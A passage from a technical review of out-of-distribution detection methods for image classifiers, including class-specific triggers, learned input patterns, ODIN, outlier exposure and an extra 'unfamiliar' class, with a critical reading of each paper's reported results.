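The source of the remaining 2.3 points is less clear. The combined score adds the predicted class's average logit over several altered copies of the image, and this averaging might help any classifier. One could test this by blending cartoons not used in training into the test images and averaging the logits in the same way, but the paper doesn't do so.

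The larger uncertainty concerns mixup, the step that lays a faint picture from another class over some of the clean training images. Adding it raised the trigger method's mean AUROC on attribution from 86.00% to 93.58%. Wang and colleagues present mixup as part of their training method and don't say that the baseline had it. Their table on mixup has rows for the baseline, triggers without mixup and triggers with mixup, but none for the baseline with mixup.

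If the baseline had no mixup, as seems likely, the fair comparison is between 73.90% and 86.00%, which credits the triggers with 12 points rather than 20. Even that figure applies only to training without mixup. How much the triggers add once a network already has mixup depends on the missing row:

| If mixup alone raised the baseline to… | …the triggers would add |
|---|---|
| 73.9% (no effect) | 19.7 points |
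| 81.5% (the same 7.6 points as with triggers) | 12.1 points |
| 89.1% (twice as much) | 4.5 points |

Another comparison suggests that mixup matters beyond its effect on the trigger reaction. The new training raised the ordinary highest-logit score by 7.75 points, and mixup raised the combined score by 7.58. The similarity could be a coincidence, but it would also fit if mixup made the class logits more informative and the triggers contributed only when the operator used them. Mixup might instead help mainly by sharpening the reaction to triggers. Wang's thesis notes the benefit of combining mixup with triggers but does not establish the reason for it.

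It's also unclear whether the face-editing networks were trained with mixup. Wang and colleagues say they kept the same settings, but also that horizontal flipping was the only augmentation they used there. If they left out mixup, that could be another reason for the smaller gain.

The 2024 version of the paper also has no results for different trigger strengths, trigger images or shares of triggered images in a batch. It does not show what happens without mismatched triggers, although the argument for the method relies on them.

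### Comparison with other methods

Wang and colleagues say that *BOSC* always surpasses the state of the art, and they repeat the claim in the abstract of the 2025 journal version. The 2024 results support a slightly weaker claim, that the method had the best average on both tasks but not the best result in every split.

The main exception is AKPF, a general open-set method that represents each known class by a prototype and generates confusing examples during training. In attribution split S3, it outperformed the trigger method on both AUROC (91.89% to 90.00%) and OSCR (91.60% to 89.99%). In face-editing split F2, Res50Vit and the trigger method practically tied on AUROC (91.66% to 91.62%), but the trigger method was a point ahead on OSCR. Res50Vit is an earlier method from the same research group, with an extra branch that locates the edited part of the face.

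AKPF was much less consistent across the attribution splits. Its AUROC was only 75.27% in S1 and averaged 85.38%, about 8 points behind the trigger method. But without mixup, the trigger method averaged 86.00%, less than a point ahead of AKPF. Much of its lead over AKPF, the best competitor, therefore depends on mixup, which isn't specific to triggers.

Wang and colleagues ran the competing methods with their published code and the settings from their original papers. This is a reasonable way to avoid tuning competitors badly, but the methods therefore differ in their underlying networks as well as in how they detect unfamiliar images. Several were also designed for photos of objects, where classes differ in visible shape, and not for the faint statistical traces of a generator.

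The face-editing results show how much the choice of network can matter. The plain EfficientNet-B4 had the highest clean accuracy of all seven methods in every split. Its mean AUROC of 87.39% also beat three of the four general open-set methods. Leaving out this baseline would have made the triggers look more useful than they are.

The attribution table contains at least one other error. For SiaVerify, a method that compares pairs of images, it lists an OSCR area of 82.31% and an AUROC of 82.24% in split S1. The OSCR area can't exceed the AUROC, because it counts only accepted familiar images that are also classified correctly. The error is too small to affect the ranking.

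### Processed images and new versions of known generators

To test robustness to image processing, Wang and colleagues changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of their test images, blurred them, and compressed them as JPEG files. The attribution networks had been trained with JPEG compression, but none of the other changes.

On attribution, the method labelled processed images about as accurately as its competitors, but Wang and colleagues report that it led them by more than 10 points in both AUROC and OSCR under every kind of processing. JPEG compression reduced performance most, even though it was the only processing included in training. On face edits, the method had the best OSCR throughout, but AKPF and Res50Vit had a slightly higher AUROC after contrast changes.

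Wang and colleagues attribute this robustness to the triggers, which the processing doesn't alter. The results fit that explanation but don't test it. Mixup is also meant to improve robustness, and they don't report how the same network performs on processed images when the operator ignores the triggers. Adding the trigger before compressing the image would be another useful test, because performance should drop if intact triggers are the reason for the robustness.

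A different problem arises when someone retrains a known architecture. The classes in *BOSC* are architectures, so an image from a new StyleGAN2 model should still count as StyleGAN2. Wang and colleagues tested models that were absent from training but shared an architecture with a known class:

| Known architecture | What differed in the new model | Accuracy | OSCR area |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | training method | 99.84% | 92.15% |
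| DDPM | training method | 100% | 85.89% |
| Taming Transformer | photos used to train the generator | 98.20% | 82.53% |
| StyleGAN3 | image resolution | 99.35% | 78.17% |
| LSGM | number of training stages | 99.60% | 76.46% |
| Latent Diffusion | photos used to train the generator | 77.63% | 71.3% |

Accuracy stayed above 98% for every architecture except Latent Diffusion, but the OSCR area was often far below the 90–95% of the main tests. The clearest example is LSGM. The network labelled 99.6% of LSGM images correctly, yet many of them must have had detection scores no higher than those of unfamiliar images. A threshold strict enough to reject unknown architectures would also reject many of these correctly labelled images.

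Flagging an image from a retrained generator is a false alarm if an investigator wants to know which architecture made it. The warning is reasonable if the question is whether the image came from the same source as the training data, because a retrained generator is a new source. The score seems to respond partly to the particular models in the training set, not only to their architectures. Wang and colleagues expect that training on several models per architecture would help, but they haven't tested this.

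The Latent Diffusion result is also hard to interpret. According to the table of new models, the generator used in training the classifier had learned from CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, and the new one from FFHQ, a set of portraits from the web. But the paper's list of training classes includes Latent Diffusion under both photo sets. The paper also reports an OSCR area of 78.17% for StyleGAN3, while Wang's thesis reports 87.22%, and neither explains the difference.

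The choice of photo sets could also have affected the main tests. In split S1, the DDPM and BEGAN images are in the style of CelebA, while the StyleGAN2 and Taming Transformer images are in the style of FFHQ. A network could use the look of the photos to tell some of these classes apart, instead of relying only on the generator's traces, which may partly explain why accuracy was so close to 100%.

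### Replications and later tests

At the end of November 2025, a few months after publication, a library catalogue listed no articles citing the journal version of Wang and colleagues' paper. No independent replication or direct successor seems to have appeared since, so the evidence for class-specific triggers still comes from the group that invented them.

*WILD* (Bongini, Mandelli and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Tondi and Barni, offers a more demanding attribution test, with images from ten known and ten unfamiliar generators. The known ones include commercial systems such as Midjourney, DALL·E 3 and Adobe Firefly, whereas none of the architectures in *BOSC* is newer than 2022. All ten known generators received the same 1,000 text prompts, so a classifier can't separate them by subject matter. Half of the images also come in versions with one, two or three processing steps,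 such as resizing, rotation and compression.

*WILD* would also be harder for the trigger method because it has only 500 training images per generator, while *BOSC* had 16,000. With ten classes and the *BOSC* settings, the network would see about 80 examples of each mismatched pairing. The unfamiliar images are a less controlled test than the known ones, because Bongini and colleagues didn't match the prompts for the unfamiliar generators to those for the known generators, and some unfamiliar generators don't take text prompts. A detector might therefore reject some images because of what they show.

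*One for All* (2026), another recent paper on attribution, aims to check whether a particular generator made an image, even if that generator was absent from training. It simulates the frequency patterns that more than a trillion possible generator architectures might leave in an image, and it uses no planted triggers.

Wang and colleagues also planned to try their method on image classification outside forensics. No such results seem to have been published, so it is unclear whether class-specific triggers would work for ordinary photos of animals or vehicles.

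## Learning one pattern to add to every input

A builder can plant class-specific triggers only while training the network, but someone with a finished classifier, perhaps one too expensive to retrain, can still change its inputs. Qizhou Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *BOSC*, learn a single pattern, add it to every test image and compute an ordinary detection score from the result.

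The method builds on model reprogramming, which adapts a fixed model to a new task by changing its input. Reprogramming began as an attack in which an outsider could steal computing power from an image-recognition service by adding a pattern to each input that made the service perform an unrelated task. Researchers later used it legitimately, for example to make a network trained on everyday photos classify biomedical images. *Whispering to a Blackbox* (2026) applies the idea to a fixed text-reading program and calls the learned change a visual prompt, by analogy with the text prompts that steer a language model.

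### Free energy as a detection score

Wang's team learned separate patterns for two detection scores. One is softmax confidence. The other is the free-energy score,

s(x) = log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

where the z's are the logits. The name comes from statistical physics, which uses a similar sum over the possible states of a system. If each logit is the negative energy of a state and the temperature is 1, the score equals the system's free energy with the sign reversed. A higher score means a more familiar input.

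The free-energy score lies between the top logit and the top logit plus log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes. It is close to the top logit whenever one class clearly leads. The logarithm of softmax confidence equals the top logit minus the free-energy score, so softmax confidence loses the overall level of evidence.

### How to learn the pattern

The pattern w has the same shape as an input. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels it consists of 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the network's weights. It starts as very faint random noise, and each round of training improves it in five steps:

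1. Draw a batch of familiar training images and an equal number of images made of random noise.
2. Add w to all of them and run them through the fixed network.
3. Compute the loss L(w) = Σ ℓ_fam(x + w) + β Σ ℓ_unf(ε + w), where x is a familiar image, ε is a noise image and β sets the weight of the noise.
4. Find the direction in which changing w would increase the loss fastest, and take a short step that way to get a slightly worse pattern, w + κ.
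5. Compute the gradient of the loss at w + κ, then return to w and move each of its values a fixed distance up or down, according to the sign of that gradient.

The last two steps are a form of sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours patterns that still work well when changed slightly.

The noise stands in for unfamiliar images, which the operator doesn't have. Training on it adjusts the pattern to produce a low score when the image underneath contains nothing familiar. Wang and colleagues expect the score to stay low for photos of unknown classes too, because training never adjusted the pattern to raise it for them. One weakness, shared with class-specific triggers, is that training includes no unfamiliar photos. A photo of an unknown animal has much more in common with the familiar photos than random noise does.

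The two losses depend on the score. For softmax confidence they are

ℓ_fam = −log p_y
ℓ_unf = −(log p₁ + … + log p_K) / K

Here p_y is the probability of the correct class. The first loss falls as p_y rises, and the second is smallest when every class has the same probability. With ten classes, the second loss is 2.30 if each class gets 10%, and 4.15 if one gets 91% and the others 1% each.

For the free-energy score they are

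ℓ_fam = exp(−z₁/T₁) + … + exp(−z_K/T₁)
ℓ_unf = exp(z₁/T₂) + … + exp(z_K/T₂)

where T₁ and T₂ are constants that the operator tunes. Wang and colleagues left out the logarithm because it made the optimisation numerically difficult. The unfamiliar loss does what the score needs, since it pushes the highest logits down hardest. The familiar loss is less direct. It contains no label, and the lowest logits dominate it. For a cat photo with logits of 6, 2 and 1, and with T₁ = 1, the cat logit contributes only 0.5% of the loss. Training therefore mostly raises the logits of classes that the image doesn't belong to.

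### Detection results

The main experiments used WideResNet-40-2, a fairly small image classifier, on three sets of familiar photos: CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). The unfamiliar images came from three collections of scenes (iSUN, LSUN and Places365), a collection of textures, and the house-number photos in SVHN. The table gives averages over these five sources.

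| Familiar data | Score | FPR95, no pattern | FPR95, pattern | AUROC, no pattern | AUROC, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 55.70% | 42.86% | 89.82% | 92.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | Free energy | 37.67% | 23.69% | 90.56% | 95.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 82.97% | 79.98% | 73.88% | 77.57% |
| CIFAR-100 | Free energy | 81.61% | 77.07% | 76.50% | 79.93% |
| ImageNet | Softmax | 55.20% | 39.95% | 88.54% | 90.99% |
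| ImageNet | Free energy | 52.65% | 43.81% | 87.70% | 89.28% |

(The ImageNet figures are the means of the five separate results, which differ slightly from the averages that Wang's team printed. The largest discrepancy is in the free-energy AUROC without a pattern. They give it as 86.14%, which makes the gain look nearly twice as large.)

Every average improved, and the gains on CIFAR-10 persisted across five random starts. Adding the pattern lowered the free-energy score's mean FPR95 over those runs from 37.9% to 24.8%. On CIFAR-100, though, more than three-quarters of the unfamiliar images still passed the threshold as familiar.

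The ImageNet results vary widely between sources of unfamiliar images. With softmax confidence, adding the pattern cut FPR95 from 52% to 12% on iSUN and from 55% to 12% on LSUN, which more than accounts for the average gain. FPR95 barely changed on Places365 (73% to 71%) and rose from 28% to 45% on house numbers. The free-energy pattern had the opposite effect on house numbers, cutting FPR95 from 28% to 13%. An operator who doesn't know which unfamiliar images will turn up can't tell whether a given pattern will help or hurt.

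The benefit also shrank on a stronger network. On ImageNet, adding a pattern to a vision transformer (a larger and more recent design) lowered its FPR95 with the free-energy score from 21.6% to 20.6%. Wang and colleagues explain that a network that already detects unfamiliar inputs well has less room for improvement. Switching to the transformer alone helped much more than adding a pattern to the smaller network.

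The Mahalanobis score, which can also be applied to a finished classifier, measures how far an image's internal features lie from the centres of the known classes. On CIFAR-100 its FPR95 (lower is better) was 55.6%, more than 20 points below that of the free-energy score with a pattern. On CIFAR-10 the free-energy score with a pattern did better, at 23.7% against 34.2%. A pattern could in principle be combined with the Mahalanobis score, but Wang's team left this out because a suitable loss is difficult to design for that score.

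Of the other detectors combined with patterns, ReAct improved the most. It caps unusually large values inside the network, and adding a pattern reduced its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 57.6% to 38.9%. A pattern helped slightly even when the network had already trained on example outliers (21.0% to 19.1%).

Scenes, textures and house numbers look quite different from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. For a harder test, Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, because its photos have the same style but show other classes. The free-energy FPR95 fell only from 52.3% to 49.8%. It fell to 47.9% when training also used familiar photos rotated by 90 degrees as stand-ins for unfamiliar ones.

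The softmax results of that test are hard to believe. FPR95 was 90.1% without a pattern and 88.3% with one, and the AUROC with the pattern was 53%, barely better than chance. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) reports an FPR95 of 53.1% for plain softmax confidence on the same two datasets. It used a different network, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

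### Which parts of the training matter

Setting β to zero removes the noise images from the loss. On CIFAR-10, the pattern then still reduced FPR95 by about a third as much as usual with either score. On CIFAR-100, the softmax FPR95 was 83.3%, about the same as without a pattern, and the free-energy FPR95 rose from 81.6% without a pattern to 93.2%. Learning to score familiar images highly is evidently not enough to reduce FPR95 when there are many classes.

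Wang's team tried replacing the noise with real photos from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photos of 200 kinds of object. The average for softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, but FPR95 on house numbers rose from 27% to 67%. They suspect that the pattern adapted to the particular outliers in training, which were unlike those in the test. Noise at least avoids favouring one kind of unfamiliar photo over another.

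The benefit of sharpness-aware minimisation is less certain. In the experiment that varied the length of its extra step, the softmax FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 43.0% without the step and 39.1% at the best setting. But in the main results it was 42.9% at the same setting, almost the same as without the step. For the free-energy score, the difference was only one point. Too long a step raised the softmax FPR95 to 60.0%, above the 55.7% for unaltered images.

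The operator also has to choose the noise strength, β and the other settings. Wang and colleagues tuned them on validation images that apparently came from the same unfamiliar collections as the test images, so the main results may overstate how well the method works. They checked this by tuning on Tiny ImageNet instead. For softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, the method still lowered average FPR95 from 54.4% to 39.8%, but FPR95 on Places365 rose from 60.1% to 65.9%.

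A pattern learned on one dataset doesn't carry over to another. When Wang's team applied a CIFAR-10 pattern to CIFAR-100, the FPR95 was 94.8%, about what random scores would give. However, on CIFAR-10, a pattern learned for the free-energy score also worked with softmax confidence, with a slightly lower FPR95 than the pattern designed for softmax confidence (40.2% versus 42.9%).

### Label the clean image, score the patterned one

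The pattern leaves the centre of an image mostly intact but swamps its edges. This makes the image harder to classify:

| Image that the network labels | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.84% | 75.96% |
| With the softmax pattern | 91.85% | 72.03% |
| With the free-energy pattern | 93.49% | 74.08% |

On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the softmax pattern adds 299 errors to the original 516, an increase of 58%. The free-energy pattern adds 135, or 26%.

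An operator can avoid this loss by running the network twice, once on the clean image for the label and once on the patterned image for the score. Because the weights haven't changed, accuracy on clean images stays at 94.84% on CIFAR-10 and 75.96% on CIFAR-100. This doesn't work for a builder who plants class-specific triggers, because that training changes the weights and can reduce accuracy even on clean images.

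The method adds at most one forward pass per image. If the operator scores the patterned image first and labels only the images that pass the threshold, a system that accepts 80% of its inputs needs an average of 1.8 passes per image. The number of passes doesn't grow with the number of classes, whereas it does with class-specific triggers.

Wang and colleagues don't seem to have done this. They measured accuracy on patterned images and recommended the free-energy score partly because it loses less accuracy, which would hardly matter if the label came from the clean image. They also don't report accuracy on patterned ImageNet images.

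Splitting the two jobs creates a small problem, because the network may choose one class for the clean image and another for the patterned one. On CIFAR-10, the softmax pattern lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points, so it must change the predicted class for at least 3% of familiar images. If the clean image is labelled "cat", high confidence that the patterned one shows a dog is poor support for that label. An operator could treat the disagreement as another warning sign, though this would also reject some familiar images. The problem is smaller with the free-energy score, which adds up the evidence for all classes instead of measuring confidence in one.

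### A separate perturbation for each image

ODIN, an earlier method, also separated labelling from scoring. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* states that the network should classify the original image once the detector has accepted it. ODIN also alters the input of a trained classifier, but it computes a new alteration for every image.

It first runs the image through the network and finds the top class. It then works backwards through the network to find how each pixel affects the confidence in that class, and shifts every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises it:

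x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log p_max(x; T))

A second forward pass on x̃ gives the detection score. This nudge tends to raise confidence more on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones, and the method relies on that difference. Scoring an image this way takes two forward passes and one backward pass, while a learned pattern requires only an addition and one forward pass.

ODIN divides all logits by the temperature T in the formula, typically 1,000, before applying softmax. This makes the probabilities almost equal. A cat photo with logits of 6, 2 and 1 gets a confidence of 33.43%, and a truck photo with logits of −1, −4 and −5 gets 33.41%. These numbers rank images by the gap between the top logit and the average logit, a gap of 3 for the cat and 2.33 for the truck, but they are useless as probabilities.

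In the original tests, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with crops of Tiny ImageNet photos as the unfamiliar data. However, its inventors had tuned T and ε on 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset, which a real operator rarely has. The inventors report that the choice of tuning data made little difference.

Later tests were much less favourable. Chen and colleagues compared detectors on OpenOOD, a shared benchmark, using a CIFAR-10 classifier and six unfamiliar datasets. ODIN did worse than plain softmax confidence, with an average FPR95 of 63.8% against 37.2%. Their explanation is that familiar images usually have high confidence already, so the nudge adds little, while it gives falsely high confidence to unfamiliar images that resemble the training data.

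Their method, PRO, therefore does the reverse. It alters the image over several steps to reduce confidence and keeps the lowest score it finds. Confidence should fall further on unfamiliar images, because the network wasn't trained to be stable on them. PRO reduced the average softmax FPR95 from 37.2% to 31.4%, but improved AUROC by only 0.2 points. The best version, on a network trained to withstand disturbed inputs, reached an FPR95 of 19.8% and an AUROC of 95.0%.

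Learned patterns may fail in the same way as ODIN, since they also raise the scores of familiar images. The noise in the loss is meant to stop scores rising for all inputs, but it protects only weakly against false confidence in unfamiliar images that closely resemble the training data. The small gain on CIFAR-100 photos is consistent with that.

### Reprogramming text-image models and graph networks

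Researchers have since applied reprogramming to larger general-purpose models. In *Model Reprogramming Outperforms Fine-tuning on Out-of-distribution Data in Text-Image Encoders*, Geng and Chen (2024) reprogrammed CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog". They resized each image, added a learned border around it, and learned a change to how the model represents the words of the captions. A second version mixes the resulting features with those of the unaltered image and caption.

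Their aim was to adapt CLIP to a particular list of classes, so the training loss had no term for unfamiliar inputs. They then measured detection with ordinary softmax confidence:

| Version of CLIP | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ImageNet | FPR95, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 89.23% | 24.95% | 59.44% | 63.67% |
| All weights retrained | 96.24% | 42.89% | 73.14% | 77.62% |
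| Reprogrammed, mixed with original features | 95.56% | 21.75% | 72.63% | 65.36% |

Retraining all the weights made the model more accurate but much worse at detecting unfamiliar images. The mixed version gained nearly as much accuracy and avoided most of the loss in detection. It detected unfamiliar images better than the unchanged model on CIFAR-10 but slightly worse on ImageNet. Geng and Chen note that reprogramming generally works less well when there are many classes.

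The added border improved accuracy here, whereas the added pattern reduced it in the 2022 experiments, probably because the models had been trained differently beforehand. CLIP had not been trained for these lists of classes, so it had much to gain from adapting to them. The earlier classifiers had already been trained on exactly the test classes, so an added pattern could do little to help them predict the label, and it obscured the image.

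The recent methods most similar to the added pattern work on graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. *GOODAT* (2024) describes a 2023 method called AAGOD, which attaches a learned module called an amplifier to a trained graph network and uses the original training set to prepare it for detection. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a trained network but learns to change the strengths of the edges in each input graph. It uses two generators, one for changes specific to a class and one for changes that apply to all classes. Across ten datasets, it reports a relative improvement of 3.63% in AUROC over the best earlier graph detector, which would raise a score of 80% to about 83%.

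## Training the classifier to signal unfamiliarity without a trigger

A builder who can retrain the network may not need a trigger. Training can make the classifier less confident on unfamiliar images, or give it a separate output for them. The operator then reads the signal from a single pass over the clean image.

The hard part is finding something to stand in for unfamiliar images during training. The class-specific trigger method uses familiar images with the wrong cartoon as stand-ins. The methods below use photos from other sources, damaged copies of the training images, or artificial points inside the network.

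### Low confidence on example outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced outlier exposure in 2018, and later methods still measure themselves against it. The builder collects images that show none of the known classes. The network learns to classify familiar images as usual and to give every class the same probability on the outliers:

L = Σ −log p_y over familiar images
 + λ Σ −(log p₁ + … + log p_K)/K over outliers

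Here p_y is the probability of the correct class, and λ sets how much the outliers count in the loss. The second sum has the same form as the noise loss for the added softmax pattern, but here it changes the network's weights.

With the truck photo from the first example as an outlier and λ = 0.5, the cat photo contributes 0.02 to the loss. The truck, which the network classifies as a cat with 94% confidence, has a penalty of 2.40, so the total loss is 1.22. If the network assigned the truck equal probabilities for all three classes, the penalty would fall to its minimum of 1.10 and the total to 0.57.

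The penalty's gradient for each logit is that class's probability minus 1/K. For the truck, the gradients are 0.60 for cat, −0.29 for dog and −0.32 for horse, so a training step lowers the cat logit and raises the other two. The gradients sum to zero, apart from rounding. Outlier exposure therefore changes the gaps between logits and, like softmax, is unaffected by their overall level.

Energy fine-tuning, from 2020, trains the level of the free-energy score instead, penalising familiar images that score too low and outliers that score too high. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier with each method. Outlier exposure lowered the average FPR95 from 77.2% to 70.6%, and energy fine-tuning lowered it to 49.4%. Clean accuracy hardly changed, from 77.3%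 to 77.1% with outlier exposure and 76.8% with energy fine-tuning. A variant of outlier exposure that searches for harder outliers reached an FPR95 of 54.3%, but its accuracy fell to 74.1%.

### How much depends on the outliers

Rashid and colleagues used 300,000 assorted photos as outliers. Outlier exposure from the start of training cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's FPR95 from 42.1% to 2.7% on house numbers, and from 58.8% to 33.4% on CIFAR-100 photos, which look much more like the training data. A CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10 photos did not benefit (79.2% without exposure, 80.7% with it).

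Poorly matched outliers can also make detection worse. In *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (CVPR 2026), Regmi tested classifiers whose training images contain a misleading clue. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds usually appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land. The unfamiliar test images have the same kinds of background but neither kind of bird. Outlier exposure with photos of cars raised AUROC on Waterbirds from 77.2% to 92.6%, but on a similar test with CelebA portraits, it lowered AUROC from 82.5% to 70.2%. Regmi suggests that outside photos may lack the misleading clues that unfamiliar images share with familiar ones.

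The builder also has to remove any outliers that show a known class, such as cats. Otherwise, training raises the classifier's confidence on cats in one batch and lowers it in the next.

### Outliers made from the training images

Regmi avoids outside photos by damaging the training images. The aim is to destroy the object and keep the background:

1. Run a training image x through the network and compute G, the effect of each pixel on the logit of the correct class.
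2. Where backgrounds are misleading, keep only the largest effects and set the rest to zero.
3. Add a large multiple of the effects to the image, giving x′ = x + αG.
4. Train the network to label x correctly and to give every class the same probability on x′.

ODIN moves an image in a similar direction at test time, but only by a tiny amount. Here the step is large enough to ruin the bird in the image while still raising the logit for "waterbird". This makes the image a difficult outlier, because the network tends to assign it high confidence.

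The direction of the step matters. On a dataset of car models, ordinary training gave an AUROC of 87.1%. Adding the effects raised it to 91.9%, while subtracting them lowered it to 86.3% and shuffling the important pixels lowered it to 85.4%.

Regmi also standardises the features, the numbers that feed the last layer, so that each image's features have a mean of zero and a fixed spread. Every feature vector then has the same length, so the network can't become more confident just by lengthening it. On the car models this raised AUROC from 90.2% to 91.9%.

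| Familiar data | Network | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, new training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-18 | 77.18% | 97.48% | 93.72% | 93.59% |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 82.53% | 86.50% | 96.72% | 96.58% |
| Aircraft models | ResNet-50 | 80.53% | 89.75% | 87.85% | 89.61% |
| Car models | ResNet-50 | 87.12% | 91.86% | 92.73% | 94.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 91.06% | 98.32% | 95.06% | 94.95% |
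| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 78.48% | 91.35% | 77.25% | 76.63% |
| ImageNet-100 | ResNet-34 | 88.80% | 94.02% | 87.33% | 87.27% |

(The table leaves out FPR95 because Regmi counts familiar images wrongly rejected, not unfamiliar images wrongly accepted.)

The aircraft and car results are the most impressive because the unfamiliar images there show other models of aircraft and car. Accuracy rose on both and fell by at most 0.62 points elsewhere. However, the "ordinary" columns use softmax confidence, which is a weak baseline. On Waterbirds, a better score called SCALE reached 91.9% on an ordinary network, and the new training improved on that by less than 6 points. On CIFAR-100, the best score on an ordinary network was 82.5%, and the new training still improved on it by about 9 points.

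The paper's formula for the outlier penalty doesn't match the derivative it gives, so anyone rebuilding the method should check which one they use. The formula is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, but the derivative belongs to the divergence taken in the opposite direction. That opposite divergence equals the outlier-exposure penalty plus a constant. The formula as written has little effect on outliers the classifier is confident about, which are the ones that need correcting. With three classes and a confidence of 99.9%, its gradient on the top logit would be 0.008 instead of 0.67.

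### Background regions as outliers

Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also use backgrounds, but treat the background itself as the outlier. A convolutional network turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, each describing one region, then averages them for the last layer. Ye and colleagues instead apply the last layer to each region's vector separately. They count a region as background if the layer gives the image's correct class a probability below a threshold. The threshold is the probability that guessing would give, 0.1 for ten classes and 0.01 for a hundred.

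They then fine-tune the network with the usual cross-entropy plus a penalty on long background vectors:

penalty = average of max(‖z‖ − μ, 0)

Here ‖z‖ is the length of a background vector and μ is the permitted length, set to 2 for CIFAR-100. A vector of length 5 receives a penalty of 3, and one of length 1.5 receives none. Short features produce logits close to the last layer's constant terms, so an image made up mostly of background should get a low free-energy score.

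| Familiar data | Network | FPR95, before | FPR95, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 26.69% | 15.83% | 93.17% | 97.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 69.41% | 35.20% | 83.64% | 92.11% |
| ImageNet-100 | ResNet-50 | 59.85% | 33.36% | 88.20% | 93.68% |

All of these figures use the free-energy score, so the improvement comes from the fine-tuning. Older methods that generate artificial outliers in feature space did less well in the same CIFAR-100 comparison. VOS (2022) had an AUROC of 79.0%, and NPOS (2023) had 88.3%.

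Ye and colleagues say their method mainly helps when unfamiliar images resemble familiar ones. Their CIFAR tests don't really check this, because the unfamiliar images are scenes, textures and house numbers. On ImageNet-100 the method did best against scene photos, which share backgrounds with the training images.

They don't report clean accuracy. That is a serious gap because backgrounds can help with classification (a blurry shape on water is probably a boat), and a network that learns to ignore them may make more mistakes.

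### An extra class for unfamiliar images

A builder can add a class for everything else and train it on outliers, instead of lowering confidence in the known classes. The operator then reads the probability of that class as the signal of unfamiliarity. However, an ordinary extra class isn't guaranteed to detect inputs far from the training data, because its logit grows at the same rate as the others and may be smaller than theirs.

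PreLoad, the method that Rashid and colleagues propose, makes the extra logit grow faster by squaring the features:

z_extra = w₁g₁² + w₂g₂² + … + b

The g's are the features, and all the weights w are positive. Suppose a network has one feature g, a "cat" logit of 3g and an extra logit of 0.01g² − 5. At g = 10, the cat logit is 30 and the extra logit is −4. As g grows, the extra logit overtakes the cat logit at about g = 302, and at g = 1,000 it is 9,995 while the cat logit is 3,000.

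Rashid and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the features, the extra class eventually gets the highest score as almost any input to a ReLU network is scaled up, but they don't establish how much scaling this takes. Networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, don't need this protection, because their logits stay bounded.

The researchers tested the guarantee on random images multiplied by 10,000. PreLoad had an FPR95 of 0% on every dataset. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, outlier exposure accepted all of these images. The ordinary extra class had an average FPR95 of 20% over five runs, with an error of 20 points, which is what one complete failure and four perfect runs would give.

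Results on more realistic images depend much less on the squaring:

| Training | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 51.1% | 77.3% | 77.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 95.5% | 11.7% | 77.1% | 60.2% |
| Ordinary extra class | 92.8% | 5.7% | 73.6% | 27.5% |
| PreLoad | 93.5% | 6.0% | 71.9% | 25.9% |
| PreLoad, fine-tuned | 94.5% | 12.0% | 76.8% | 39.5% |

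All five rows use WideResNet-16-4, a small image classifier. PreLoad and the ordinary extra class detect unfamiliar images about equally well, so these gains come from the extra class and its 300,000 outliers. Squaring the features protects against inputs that no camera would produce.

PreLoad lowers accuracy substantially when it trains a classifier from scratch. On CIFAR-100, accuracy falls by 5.4 points, or 540 more mistakes on 10,000 test images, even though the researchers chose PreLoad's settings to maximise accuracy on validation images. Adding the extra class to a finished classifier and fine-tuning it briefly lowers accuracy by only half a point, but a good part of the improvement in detection is lost.

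The averages also include two kinds of artificial noise. Without the noise, PreLoad's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rises from 25.9% to 32.8%. On CIFAR-10 photos, the hardest of the six sources, the fine-tuned version did worse than ordinary training (88.9% against 79.2%).

### Outlier prototypes in a fixed last layer

A classifier normally needs outliers to learn an extra class. Gong, Chen and colleagues avoid this requirement in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Prototypical Outlier Proxy* (2025) by choosing the extra classes' positions in advance. The last layer holds one weight vector per class, which the researchers call a prototype. Their method, POP, relies on well-trained features gathering around the prototype of their own class.

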